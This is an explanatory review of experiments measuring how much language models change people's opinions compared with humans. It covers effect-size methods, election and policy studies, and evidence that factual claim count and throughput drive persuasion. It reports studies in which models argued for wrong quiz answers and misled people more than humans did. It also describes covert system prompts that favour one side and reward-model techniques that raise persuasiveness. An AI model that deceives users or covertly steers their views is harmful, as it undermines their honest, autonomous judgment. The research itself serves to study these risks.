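# How persuasive language models are compared with humans, and whether asking for a balanced summary prevents influence

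## How opinion change is measured

Large language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look things up, get advice and discuss politics. Since 2023, psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have run experiments to measure how much these conversations change people's opinions and whether models are more persuasive than humans. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of the largest experiments, with 76,977 participants in the UK and 19 models.

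Researchers usually report the result of such an experiment as a single number, such as a shift of 10 percentage points. Each point is one step on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, so a 10-point shift does not mean that 10% of people changed their minds. The meaning of the number depends on what the participants did and whom the researchers compared them with.

### Persuasion, manipulation and unintended influence

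Researchers define "persuasion" differently. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use it as an umbrella term for influence that a person could in principle resist. It covers rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. They treat deception, the planting of a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses a narrower sense that is closer to everyday speech. He defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. In common use, manipulation also includes influence that exploits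 people's weaknesses.

The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is clear in theory but hard to apply in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise but also shames the client about their body. With language models, a common hard case is the one-sided selection of facts. Every statement may be true, and the reader is free to weigh each one, but the overall picture is skewed.

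A rating can rise from 40 to 55 after a sound argument or after a lie, so the size of the shift does not show whether the persuasion was manipulative. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore separately measured how often a Google model used manipulative tactics and how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed, in experiments with 10,101 people. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict the amount of change.

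Unintended influence is a change of view that nobody set out to produce. Yale University's press release *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which summaries of historical events, written in answer to simple factual queries, shifted readers' social and political opinions. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) audited five models in everyday conversations and found persuasive techniques in virtually all of them, mostly appeals to logic and to numbers. The audit measured how often models write persuasively, but not how often users change their minds. Influence is intended when a company or a campaign uses a system prompt (instructions from whoever deploys the model, which the user normally never sees) to secretly tell a model to favour one side, even if the user takes the answers for plain information.

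### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments follow the same sequence, and the one that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used is typical.

1. Adults sign up through an online panel that pays people to take surveys. They pass a short writing test and answer questions about themselves.
2. Each participant gets one political statement and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers ask three versions of the question, to reduce the noise in any single answer, and invite the participant to explain their view.
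3. A computer assigns the participant at random to a group. In the treatment groups a model tries to win the participant over to a stance that the researchers chose beforehand, either in a conversation or in a static message, a fixed text to which the participant cannot reply. The control group gets no persuasion.
4. The participant rates the same statement again straight away.
5. The researchers explain the purpose of the study, and compare the groups.

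Conversations in these experiments could run from 2 to 10 turns and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses and analyses, meaning they publicly fixed them before collecting the data, so that they could not later pick the analysis with the most favorable result.

The comparison depends on random assignment, which makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, measured or not. A difference that appears afterwards must therefore come from the treatment or from chance. Dropouts can bias the result. If people annoyed by a chatbot quit, those who remain will be easier to persuade than the group originally assigned to it, and the chatbot will look more persuasive than it was.

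In a study reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a model argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. About 5% of people left during the conversation, compared with 2.4% in the control group. To see how much this mattered, the researchers added everyone who had left back into the data and assumed that their beliefs had not changed. The estimated effect fell from about 13 points to 12.5.

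### From ratings to an effect

The simplest estimate is the average final rating in the treatment group minus the average final rating in the control group. Researchers usually improve on it by adjusting for where people started. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, give the standard equation:

final rating = a + b × starting rating + c × group

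"Group" is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the control group. The number b describes how closely final ratings follow starting ratings, and c is the effect of the treatment. For two groups the equation comes down to this:

c = (difference in mean final rating) − b × (difference in mean starting rating)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 400 people talk with a persuasive model, 400 are in the control group, and b is 0.8.

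| Invented data | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation group | 48 | 58 |
| Control group | 50 | 51 |

The final ratings differ by 7 points. The conversation group happened to start 2 points lower, and the equation adds 0.8 points for each point of that gap, so the effect is 7 − 0.8 × (−2) = 8.6 points. Measuring only the conversation group's change would have given 10.

Experiments can only estimate an effect, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. If ratings in the invented example vary as much as they do in real surveys, the interval runs from about 6.5 to 10.7. Without the adjustment for starting attitudes, it would be wider, from about 3.5 to 10.5, because much of the variation in final ratings comes from differences in where people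 began.

Wide intervals matter most when a study reports "no difference". In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues compared several versions of the same conversation. They say these comparisons could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller gap.

Some papers report effects in standard deviations instead of points. The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average, and dividing an effect by it lets readers compare studies that used different scales. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,500 people, starting attitudes had a standard deviation of about 25 points. On that scale, the invented effect of 8.6 points would be about a third of a standard deviation.

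Converting points to standard deviations can also mislead. Costello and colleagues included only people who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or above, which narrowed the range of ratings and made the standard deviation small. Their 13-point effect came to 0.88 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. The same effect would be about 0.5 if the standard deviation were 25 points.

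An average also doesn't show how many people changed sides. Among the believers in that study who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after the conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

### Why a before-and-after change can mislead

In many experiments the model takes the opposite side from the participant. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), the model argued for a higher answer when the participant's first answer was below 40, for a lower one when it was above 60, and in a randomly chosen direction in between. This design builds in a drift towards the model's side that looks like persuasion, though the design seems natural because there is little point in persuading people who already agree.

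Ratings are noisy, so a person whose settled view is about 70 may click on 78 one day and 64 the next. A group chosen for high first answers will include many people who happened to click too high, and their second answers will be lower on average even if nothing happens in between. For the same reason, people with low first answers will tend to answer higher the second time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and in a design like Orchinik and Rand's it moves answers in the direction the model is arguing.

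Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed that regression to the mean can look like conformity. They asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces and told them that a black box on the screen hid the average rating of other students. The computer had set these "averages" above or below the student's own rating. Half an hour later the students rated the faces again, and a standard analysis showed them conforming to averages they had never seen. The apparent conformity disappeared once Yu and Chen adjusted for the first rating.

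A randomised control group corrects for drift in the ratings if its members are selected by the same rule, because their ratings drift too. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 14.6 points among people who argued with the model and by 1.4 points among people who talked with it about something else. The 1.4-point fall shows how much ratings changed through noise and a second questionnaire, without any argument. In Orchinik and Rand's study, participants who received no warning about AI persuasion moved by about 8 points, which Orchinik and Rand say is not a clean estimate of the model's effect. Comparing warned with unwarned participants does give a clean estimate of the warning's effect, because the drift is the same in both groups.

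A control condition helps less when its starting ratings are not selected in the same way as those in the persuasion condition. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people judge immoral acts on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, while control ratings stayed at 5.4. But the control ratings mixed high and low starting points, so any regression to the mean would cancel out in their average. The first comparison in the paper therefore cannot exclude regression to the mean, though the researchers report further checks that did.

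The alternative is to fix the stance in advance and argue for it with everyone, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did. Their average effect was 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed, who had more room to move toward the stance. A study in which the model argues only with people who disagree will therefore tend to report a larger effect, even when its control group is sound.

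### Persuasive compared with what

Studies give their control groups different tasks. In *Hidden Persuaders*, by Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), the control group answered other political questions and had no chat. A stricter design uses an active control group, which also talks with a chatbot, but about something unrelated to the opinion under study. Costello and colleagues used cats and dogs, firefighters and the American medical system as topics. Both groups then experience the novelty of a chatbot and spend time typing, so they differ only in whether they receive the argument. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that leaned towards one option. Their results therefore show what the model added to slanted reading material, which is a harder test than comparison with an unrelated chat.

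The choice of comparison also determines which of three claims a study can support, though news reports often conflate them. The weakest claim is that a model persuades people at all, and testing it requires only a control group that receives no persuasion.

Testing whether a conversation persuades more than a static text requires a comparison group that reads a static text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues included such groups for two OpenAI models, and conversation moved opinions more than a 200-word message did, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. They also report these gaps as 41% and 52% more persuasion. These percentages sound far larger but describe the same result, because the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. The advantage of conversation may vary with the subject. For conspiracy beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that a single message tailored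 to the participant had 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

Showing that a model persuades more than a human requires an experiment with human persuaders, and the result depends on who they are and what medium they use. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, compared a chatbot with a video of a human advocate. Only the chatbot could respond to participants, so any difference in persuasion could reflect the format as well as the speaker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference in format by having both models and humans, some of them trained persuaders, type in the same chat window. Participants were not told which they were talking to. However, this limited the humans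 to text, the model's natural medium, where they could not use their voices or faces.

### Limits of survey experiments

The participants are mostly volunteers from paid online panels. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that people who would never opt into such a conversation may respond differently. Participants are also paid for their attention. Those in the 2025 experiments could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests some real interest. Still, they had come to do a survey, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up long, fact-heavy political discussions with a chatbot in their own time. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, but only field evidence can settle this.

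People's answers can also differ from what they believe or will do. Some may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. There is evidence that this has little effect on the results of survey experiments. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of attitudes to automated nuclear systems, cites work by Mummolo and Peterson, who told some respondents more about the purpose of a survey and found that the results hardly changed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that politeness towards researchers is a poor explanation for effects they could still detect months later.

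Behaviour is worth measuring separately from attitudes, because earlier work cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that effects on the two can be uncorrelated. Some teams have begun to do this by asking participants to donate or commit money.

Most studies measure the effect of a single conversation minutes after it ends, with participants in the United States or the United Kingdom. Outside the laboratory, people may return to a chatbot every day, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and people who argue the opposite. Akbulut and colleagues also ran their experiments in India and found significant differences between the countries, so an effect measured accurately in one country may not hold in another.

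## Language models compared with ordinary people

Studies from 2023 to 2025 disagreed about whether language models persuade as well as people do. Some found no difference, others found that models did better, and a few found that humans did slightly better. Much of the disagreement arose because researchers tested different things. The models ranged from OpenAI's GPT-3 to Anthropic's far more capable Claude 3.7. Some models wrote a single message and others held a conversation. The humans were survey participants in some experiments and political professionals in others.

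### Written messages

The early experiments compared short texts. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reported three preregistered experiments conducted in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote messages that each supported one policy, and lay people also wrote messages for two of the policies. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading one message. A control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing.

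The models' messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban, the increases were 1.8 and 2.4 points. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. But the estimates are imprecise, and the smoking ban data fit anything from a human lead of 1.6 points to a model lead of 2.1.

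In Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Robb Willer, one of the researchers, concluded that shifts of a few points would not destabilise society. He was more concerned that the models' messages could increase polarisation, because they worked best on people who already supported the policy.

Most survey participants are not practised political writers. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with more experienced writers, eight American political consultants. The study's 4,955 participants, split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, read short messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged.

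The researchers mainly wanted to know whether posing as a party supporter makes a model more persuasive. They told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican without naming the party. On average, messages in the voice of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than messages in the other party's voice or messages GPT-4 wrote without a role. Matching the party did help by about 4 points when the message called elections rigged and when it opposed vaccine mandates. Readers recognised the intended party only 46% of the time, so the impersonation may not have been convincing.

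GPT-4 did better against the consultants. When given no role, it moved readers 3.0 points further than the consultants did with messages supporting a statement and 2.4 points further with messages opposing one. Nearly all of this lead came from right-leaning messages, where it ranged from 3.4 to 6.3 points. On left-leaning messages, GPT-4 and the consultants were about level. All eight consultants were Democrats and may have been worse at defending positions they reject, although they wrote just as much for those positions. They also worked in an unfamiliar format, whereas consultants often develop material in teams over weeks.

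More recently, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found in two studies that charity appeals by models raised more money than appeals by people, though the differences were small in absolute terms.

### A quiz with rewards for persuasion

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions, which have right answers, to compare how well a model misleads people with how well it informs them. That comparison is harder to make in experiments on policy opinions, where there is no agreed right answer. The researchers also paid human persuaders for success, since people with nothing to gain may not try very hard.

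The researchers recruited 1,242 people online and randomly assigned 354 to be persuaders and 888 to be quiz takers. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions covering trivia, common illusions and forecasts. About a fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted in real time with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a reward when the quiz taker chose the answer they promoted, and quiz takers earned one for correct answers. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

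In a follow-up study, the researchers replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. They compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first study rather than recruiting new ones, using only the trivia and illusion questions that the two studies shared. The table gives what the researchers call compliance, the percentage of questions on which quiz takers chose the persuader's answer.

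| Persuader's task | Model | Human | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, all questions | 67.5 | 59.9 | 7.6 |
| Claude, right answer | 88.6 | 85.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude, wrong answer | 45.7 | 35.4 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek, all questions | 62.6 | 59.3 | 3.2 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek, right answer | 91.9 | 89.8 | 2.1 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek, wrong answer | 34.7 | 28.2 | 6.5 |

Most people would have chosen the right answer anyway, so high compliance with truthful persuaders does not mean that they changed many answers. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70% of the questions right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it steered people towards the right answer and lowered it by 15 points when it steered them towards the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy by about 8 points in either direction, so Claude was almost twice as effective at making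 people answer wrongly.

DeepSeek significantly outperformed humans only when it was deceptive, but this does not show that it is especially good at deceiving people. Quiz takers already followed truthful humans about 90% of the time, which left little room for a model to do better. DeepSeek's 2-point lead in truthful persuasion also has a margin of error of about 3 points, so its true lead could be as large as Claude's. DeepSeek and the humans also faced different groups of quiz takers at different times, so differences between the groups could explain part of any gap.

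The models' advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Compliance with Claude started about 13 points higher than compliance with the human persuaders and fell by roughly one point with each further question, while compliance with the humans held steady. The decline was concentrated in the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Their compliance with Claude then fell from 73% to 61%, but compliance with human persuaders barely changed after the same experience. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. If the pattern holds, studies of a single conversation will overstate the influence of a model that people can repeatedly catch being wrong.

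The human persuaders had a reason to try, but they were ordinary survey participants. They probably had to argue from memory, because the rules banned web searches. Claude also wrote about five times as many words per question and used more confident language. The quiz takers had little personal attachment to their answers, and people may defend their political views much harder.

### What the average shows

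*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined experiments that directly compared models with humans. A meta-analysis converts results to a common scale and averages them, giving more precise results more weight. The researchers searched for papers up to May 2025, screened 112 and kept seven, which contained 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. The seven included the quiz experiment with Claude, the study by Bai and colleagues, and an experiment in which GPT-4 debated people, sometimes with personal information about them. Others tested vaccination messages, health stories and propaganda.

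On average, models were more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, that is a model lead of half a point, with an interval from a human lead of about 1 point to a model lead of about 2.

This near-zero average measures the difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. A difference of zero could mean that both moved people by 10 points or that neither moved anyone. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average therefore combines settings where models did better with settings where they did worse. It is good evidence against a large, general advantage for the models of that period, none of them newer than Claude 3.7.

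The researchers then tested whether the model, the format or the topic explained the differences between studies. None had a significant effect on its own, but an equation that included all three accounted for 82% of the variation. In this equation, models did better against humans in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. They also did better on health than on politics, and GPT-4 did better than Claude.

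These patterns are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that the equation may fit the data too closely. The 12 comparisons contain only seven different combinations of model family, format and topic, while the equation has six adjustable numbers, so it could fit almost any set of results. Every Claude comparison was a conversation and every GPT-3 comparison was a single message, so the effects of model and format are hard to separate. The equation also ranks GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which probably reflects differences between the studies more than differences between the models.

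The studies also measured different outcomes. In the two vaccination comparisons, readers judged how effective a message seemed, but the researchers did not measure whether it changed readers' minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* cites research showing that perceived effectiveness rarely matches actual effectiveness.

In *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, Huang and Wang also found AI communicators about as persuasive as humans overall. They pooled 121 experiments on a wider range of systems, including virtual assistants and robot journalists. *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), a review of research on deception and persuasion, describes language models as roughly on a par with untrained people.

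### Newer models

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* found no advantage for Claude models over human persuasion in early 2025. Claude 3.5 was about as persuasive as a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. On three issues, Claude 3.7 was no more persuasive than campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds, and it did slightly worse on one measure.

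*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. It measured the share of people who supported a policy, so here a 10-point effect means that 10 more people in every hundred took the position the model argued for.

In August 2025, four models argued for lower college fees and against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. They shifted support on college fees by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate, and on the minimum wage by 14 points, compared with about 6 for a campaign ad. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault showed a blank page to the participants assigned to watch the ad. The researchers had to use the ad's result from an earlier study, adjusted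 for differences between the two samples.

People were again represented by a video, so these results do not show that the models would beat ordinary people in conversation. The quiz experiment tested that directly.

A second experiment, in November 2025, tested three new models and retested Grok 4. This time the models always argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

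| Date | Model | College fees | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| August | GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| August | Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| November | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| November | GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| November | Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| November | Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

Claude came first each time, and Grok came last in all but one case. Most of these figures have a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so many of the gaps between models ranked next to each other could be due to chance. The November figures for college fees are much less certain, because the effects varied greatly with the side the model took.

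The ranking also depended on the model's instructions. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used an instruction to rely on information. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction, at 20 points to Claude's 17. With the information instruction, Claude rose to 20 points and GPT-5 fell to 11, below even Grok. GPT-5's drop was larger than the overall gap of 7 points between the best and worst models.

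When given the plain instruction, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest actions such as signing a petition or calling a representative. Conversations with more of these suggestions produced larger shifts. But the researchers did not assign the suggestions at random, and a model may mostly make them to people who are already being persuaded.

It is less clear whether persuasiveness rises with general capability. For written messages, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) found sharply diminishing returns to model size. Under a logarithmic relationship, each doubling in size adds the same amount of persuasiveness, so a large model must grow far more than a small one to gain as much. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Once a model does both reliably, further growth may add little.

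Chen, Kalla and Le nevertheless conclude that recent gains in general capability are making models substantially more persuasive. The timing is consistent with this, since the models of early 2025 only matched campaign videos and those of August 2025 beat one. But the researchers had also rewritten the instructions, and the newer models wrote more. Claude 3.7 typically wrote about 280 words, while the newer models wrote about 610 in August and 760 in November. And although Grok 4 scored well on expert-level tests when it came out, it was usually the least persuasive model in these experiments.

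Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it provides a rough baseline for comparing them. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points in August to 6.0 in November, Gemini's grew from 1.4 to 2.9, and GPT went from 1.0 point behind to 3.8 ahead. All three companies with a new model gained on Grok, which would be expected if more capable models are more persuasive. However, each of these changes is small enough to be chance, and the November participants all began by disagreeing with the model.

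## The number of claims and their accuracy

The newer models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.7. This fits the leading explanation for why language models persuade so well, which is that they give people more information in a given time than a human can. Researchers have tested this explanation by telling models to use facts, forbidding them to use any, and slowing a model to human speed.

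Researchers usually measure the information in a conversation by counting its fact-checkable claims, meaning statements specific enough to verify. "Hospital waiting lists have doubled since 2019" would count whether or not it is true, but "The health service is in trouble" is too vague to count.

### Size, training and instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied several features of their models to see which features increased persuasion. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but many people took part in more than one, so there were 42,357 individuals. Each conversation was about one of 707 stances on British political issues.

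The first feature was size, which researchers measure by the computing power used in a model's initial training on a huge body of text. Among the 17 models compared, the largest had used an estimated 64,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. Each tenfold increase was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion.

Companies train their models further using methods they mostly keep secret, so a comparison of commercial models mixes the effect of size with the effect of this later training. To separate the two, the researchers gave openly available models of different sizes the same conversational training. Persuasiveness among these models rose by 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in size. Size made no reliable difference among the commercial models.

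Later training can matter more than size. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o about seven months apart, and the researchers treat them as equal in scale. The newer version moved opinions 3.5 points further than the older one. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points.

The researchers also used two methods to train models to persuade. In one, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. The other used a reward model, a second model that had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

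The reward model raised the persuasiveness of two open models from Meta's Llama family by 2.3 points, from 7.3. It made the smaller one at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a group with little money or computing power could reach a level of persuasiveness that recently required a leading company's model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

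Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The plain instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to show that other people agreed, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing. The instruction to present facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues caution that these techniques may still work well when humans use them, since people may find a model's empathy less convincing.

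### Why the information instruction did best

The instruction to use facts also produced the most claims. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. An AI system counted the claims, and its counts closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

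Random assignment shows that the instruction made the models more persuasive, but it does not show that the extra claims were the reason. A model that concentrates on evidence may also write longer replies, organise them better or sound more serious. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be weak or almost perfect.

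The reward model's results also suggest that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Using the reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would add about a third of a point, but the actual gain was 2.3 points. Either the reward model mostly picked replies that were better in other ways, or each claim added much more than 0.3 points in those conversations.

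The instruction to provide information does not work best with every model. In experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, GPT-5 was much less persuasive with it. Its effectiveness may also depend on the goal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their attitudes.

### Forbidding the use of facts

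As part of their experiments around three national elections, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues took the opposite approach and stopped a model from using facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the experiments, in which a chatbot argued for one of the two main candidates, chosen at random, and participants knew it would try to persuade them. The researchers told the model to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the participant's views.

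The American experiment took place about two months before the 2024 presidential election, with 2,306 participants. Conversations lasted around six minutes. When the chatbot discussed policy, it moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Published accounts differ on how far it moved likely Harris voters towards Trump. Waldron (2026) reports 1.5 points in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, while Gabriela Czarnek gives 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

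Both accounts describe the effects as roughly four times those of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. A campaign that replaced its ads with chatbots would not necessarily gain four times as much, because the ads were tested in separate experiments in earlier elections and the 3.9 points apply only to people who initially preferred the other candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that, averaged more widely, conversations raised support for the promoted candidate by 2 to 3 points. Ads also reach people who would not agree to discuss politics with a chatbot for six minutes.

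The effects were much larger elsewhere. Chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles who took part in the last week or two before their countries' 2025 elections. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also shifted opinions by more than 10 points.

Some of these differences might arise because the information was newer to some people than to others. Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris, while probably few people in Massachusetts had firm views on psychedelics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite research showing that voters are easier to persuade when they learn about candidates they know less well. But the main candidates in Canada and Poland were also well known. Another possible explanation is that American voters are more loyal to their parties.

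When the researchers prevented the model from citing facts and data, its persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. A 78% reduction would leave about 2 of the original 10 points.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers removed the facts themselves. However, it shows only that having some facts matters, not that 30 claims are better than 10. A chatbot that cannot mention a tax rate or a voting record is also worse at answering questions, and participants may have found it evasive.

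### Slowing the model down

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited how much information a model could deliver but still let it use facts. They compared it with 43 elite competitive debaters who had lost to the model in an earlier round and had since practised with a coaching tool built around it. The coached debaters still trailed the unrestricted model by 4.1 points.

The slowed-down model had to match the debaters' pace in that earlier round, with replies of about 51 words and an average delay of 92 seconds. The delay was easy to set, but models are bad at writing to a given length. Some kept overshooting the target and others undershot it. The researchers therefore recalculated the target each day:

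next target = (goal − share collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

"Share collected" is the fraction of the planned conversations already held. Suppose the goal is 51 words and the first half of the conversations averaged 57. The target for the second half is then (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51. In practice, the replies averaged 55 words, close to what the debaters wrote.

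| | Unrestricted model | Slowed-down model | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Delay before reply | under 1 second | 92 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Effect relative to unrestricted model | – | −4.2 points | −4.1 points |

The model's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, so any lead in either direction was small.

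The experiment randomly assigned participants to the two versions of the model, so the restriction must have caused the 4.2-point loss. But participants with the restricted version read less text, saw fewer claims and waited much longer for each reply. The experiment therefore shows that throughput (the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time) matters, but not whether length, speed or the number of claims made the difference. Participants stayed for about as many turns with both versions, so the longer waits did not make them leave early.

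With the slowed-down model, participants rated the arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, by about 12 points on each scale. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points. We would expect this pattern if participants mainly lost information. But people who have just changed their minds may also remember the arguments as stronger, so the difference in ratings could partly be a result of persuasion.

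The unrestricted model's speed may also have helped because a participant who receives 300 words at once has little opportunity to think of objections before the conversation moves on. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt it, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the model's effect did not fade faster than that of the human persuaders.

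### What the correlation leaves open

The same study compared the number of claims with persuasion across 13 groups of conversations. The groups covered several versions of the models and several kinds of human persuader, from ordinary people to champion debaters and professional canvassers. In a linear fit, the average number of claims in a group accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The fit was equally close for the human groups alone and for the models alone. When the researchers included both the number of claims and the number of words in the same equation, the number of claims was more strongly related to persuasion.

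The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 would help as much as going from 20 to 40. An extra claim therefore helps a human who makes few of them much more than a model that already makes dozens.

A close fit across 13 averages cannot prove that claims cause persuasion. The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, and the persuaders who made the most claims were also models, wrote more and replied faster. Any other quality that put the groups in roughly the same order would also fit well. Averaging also hides most of the variation between individual conversations, so an R² of 0.89 does not mean that the number of claims in one conversation would predict its effect as accurately.

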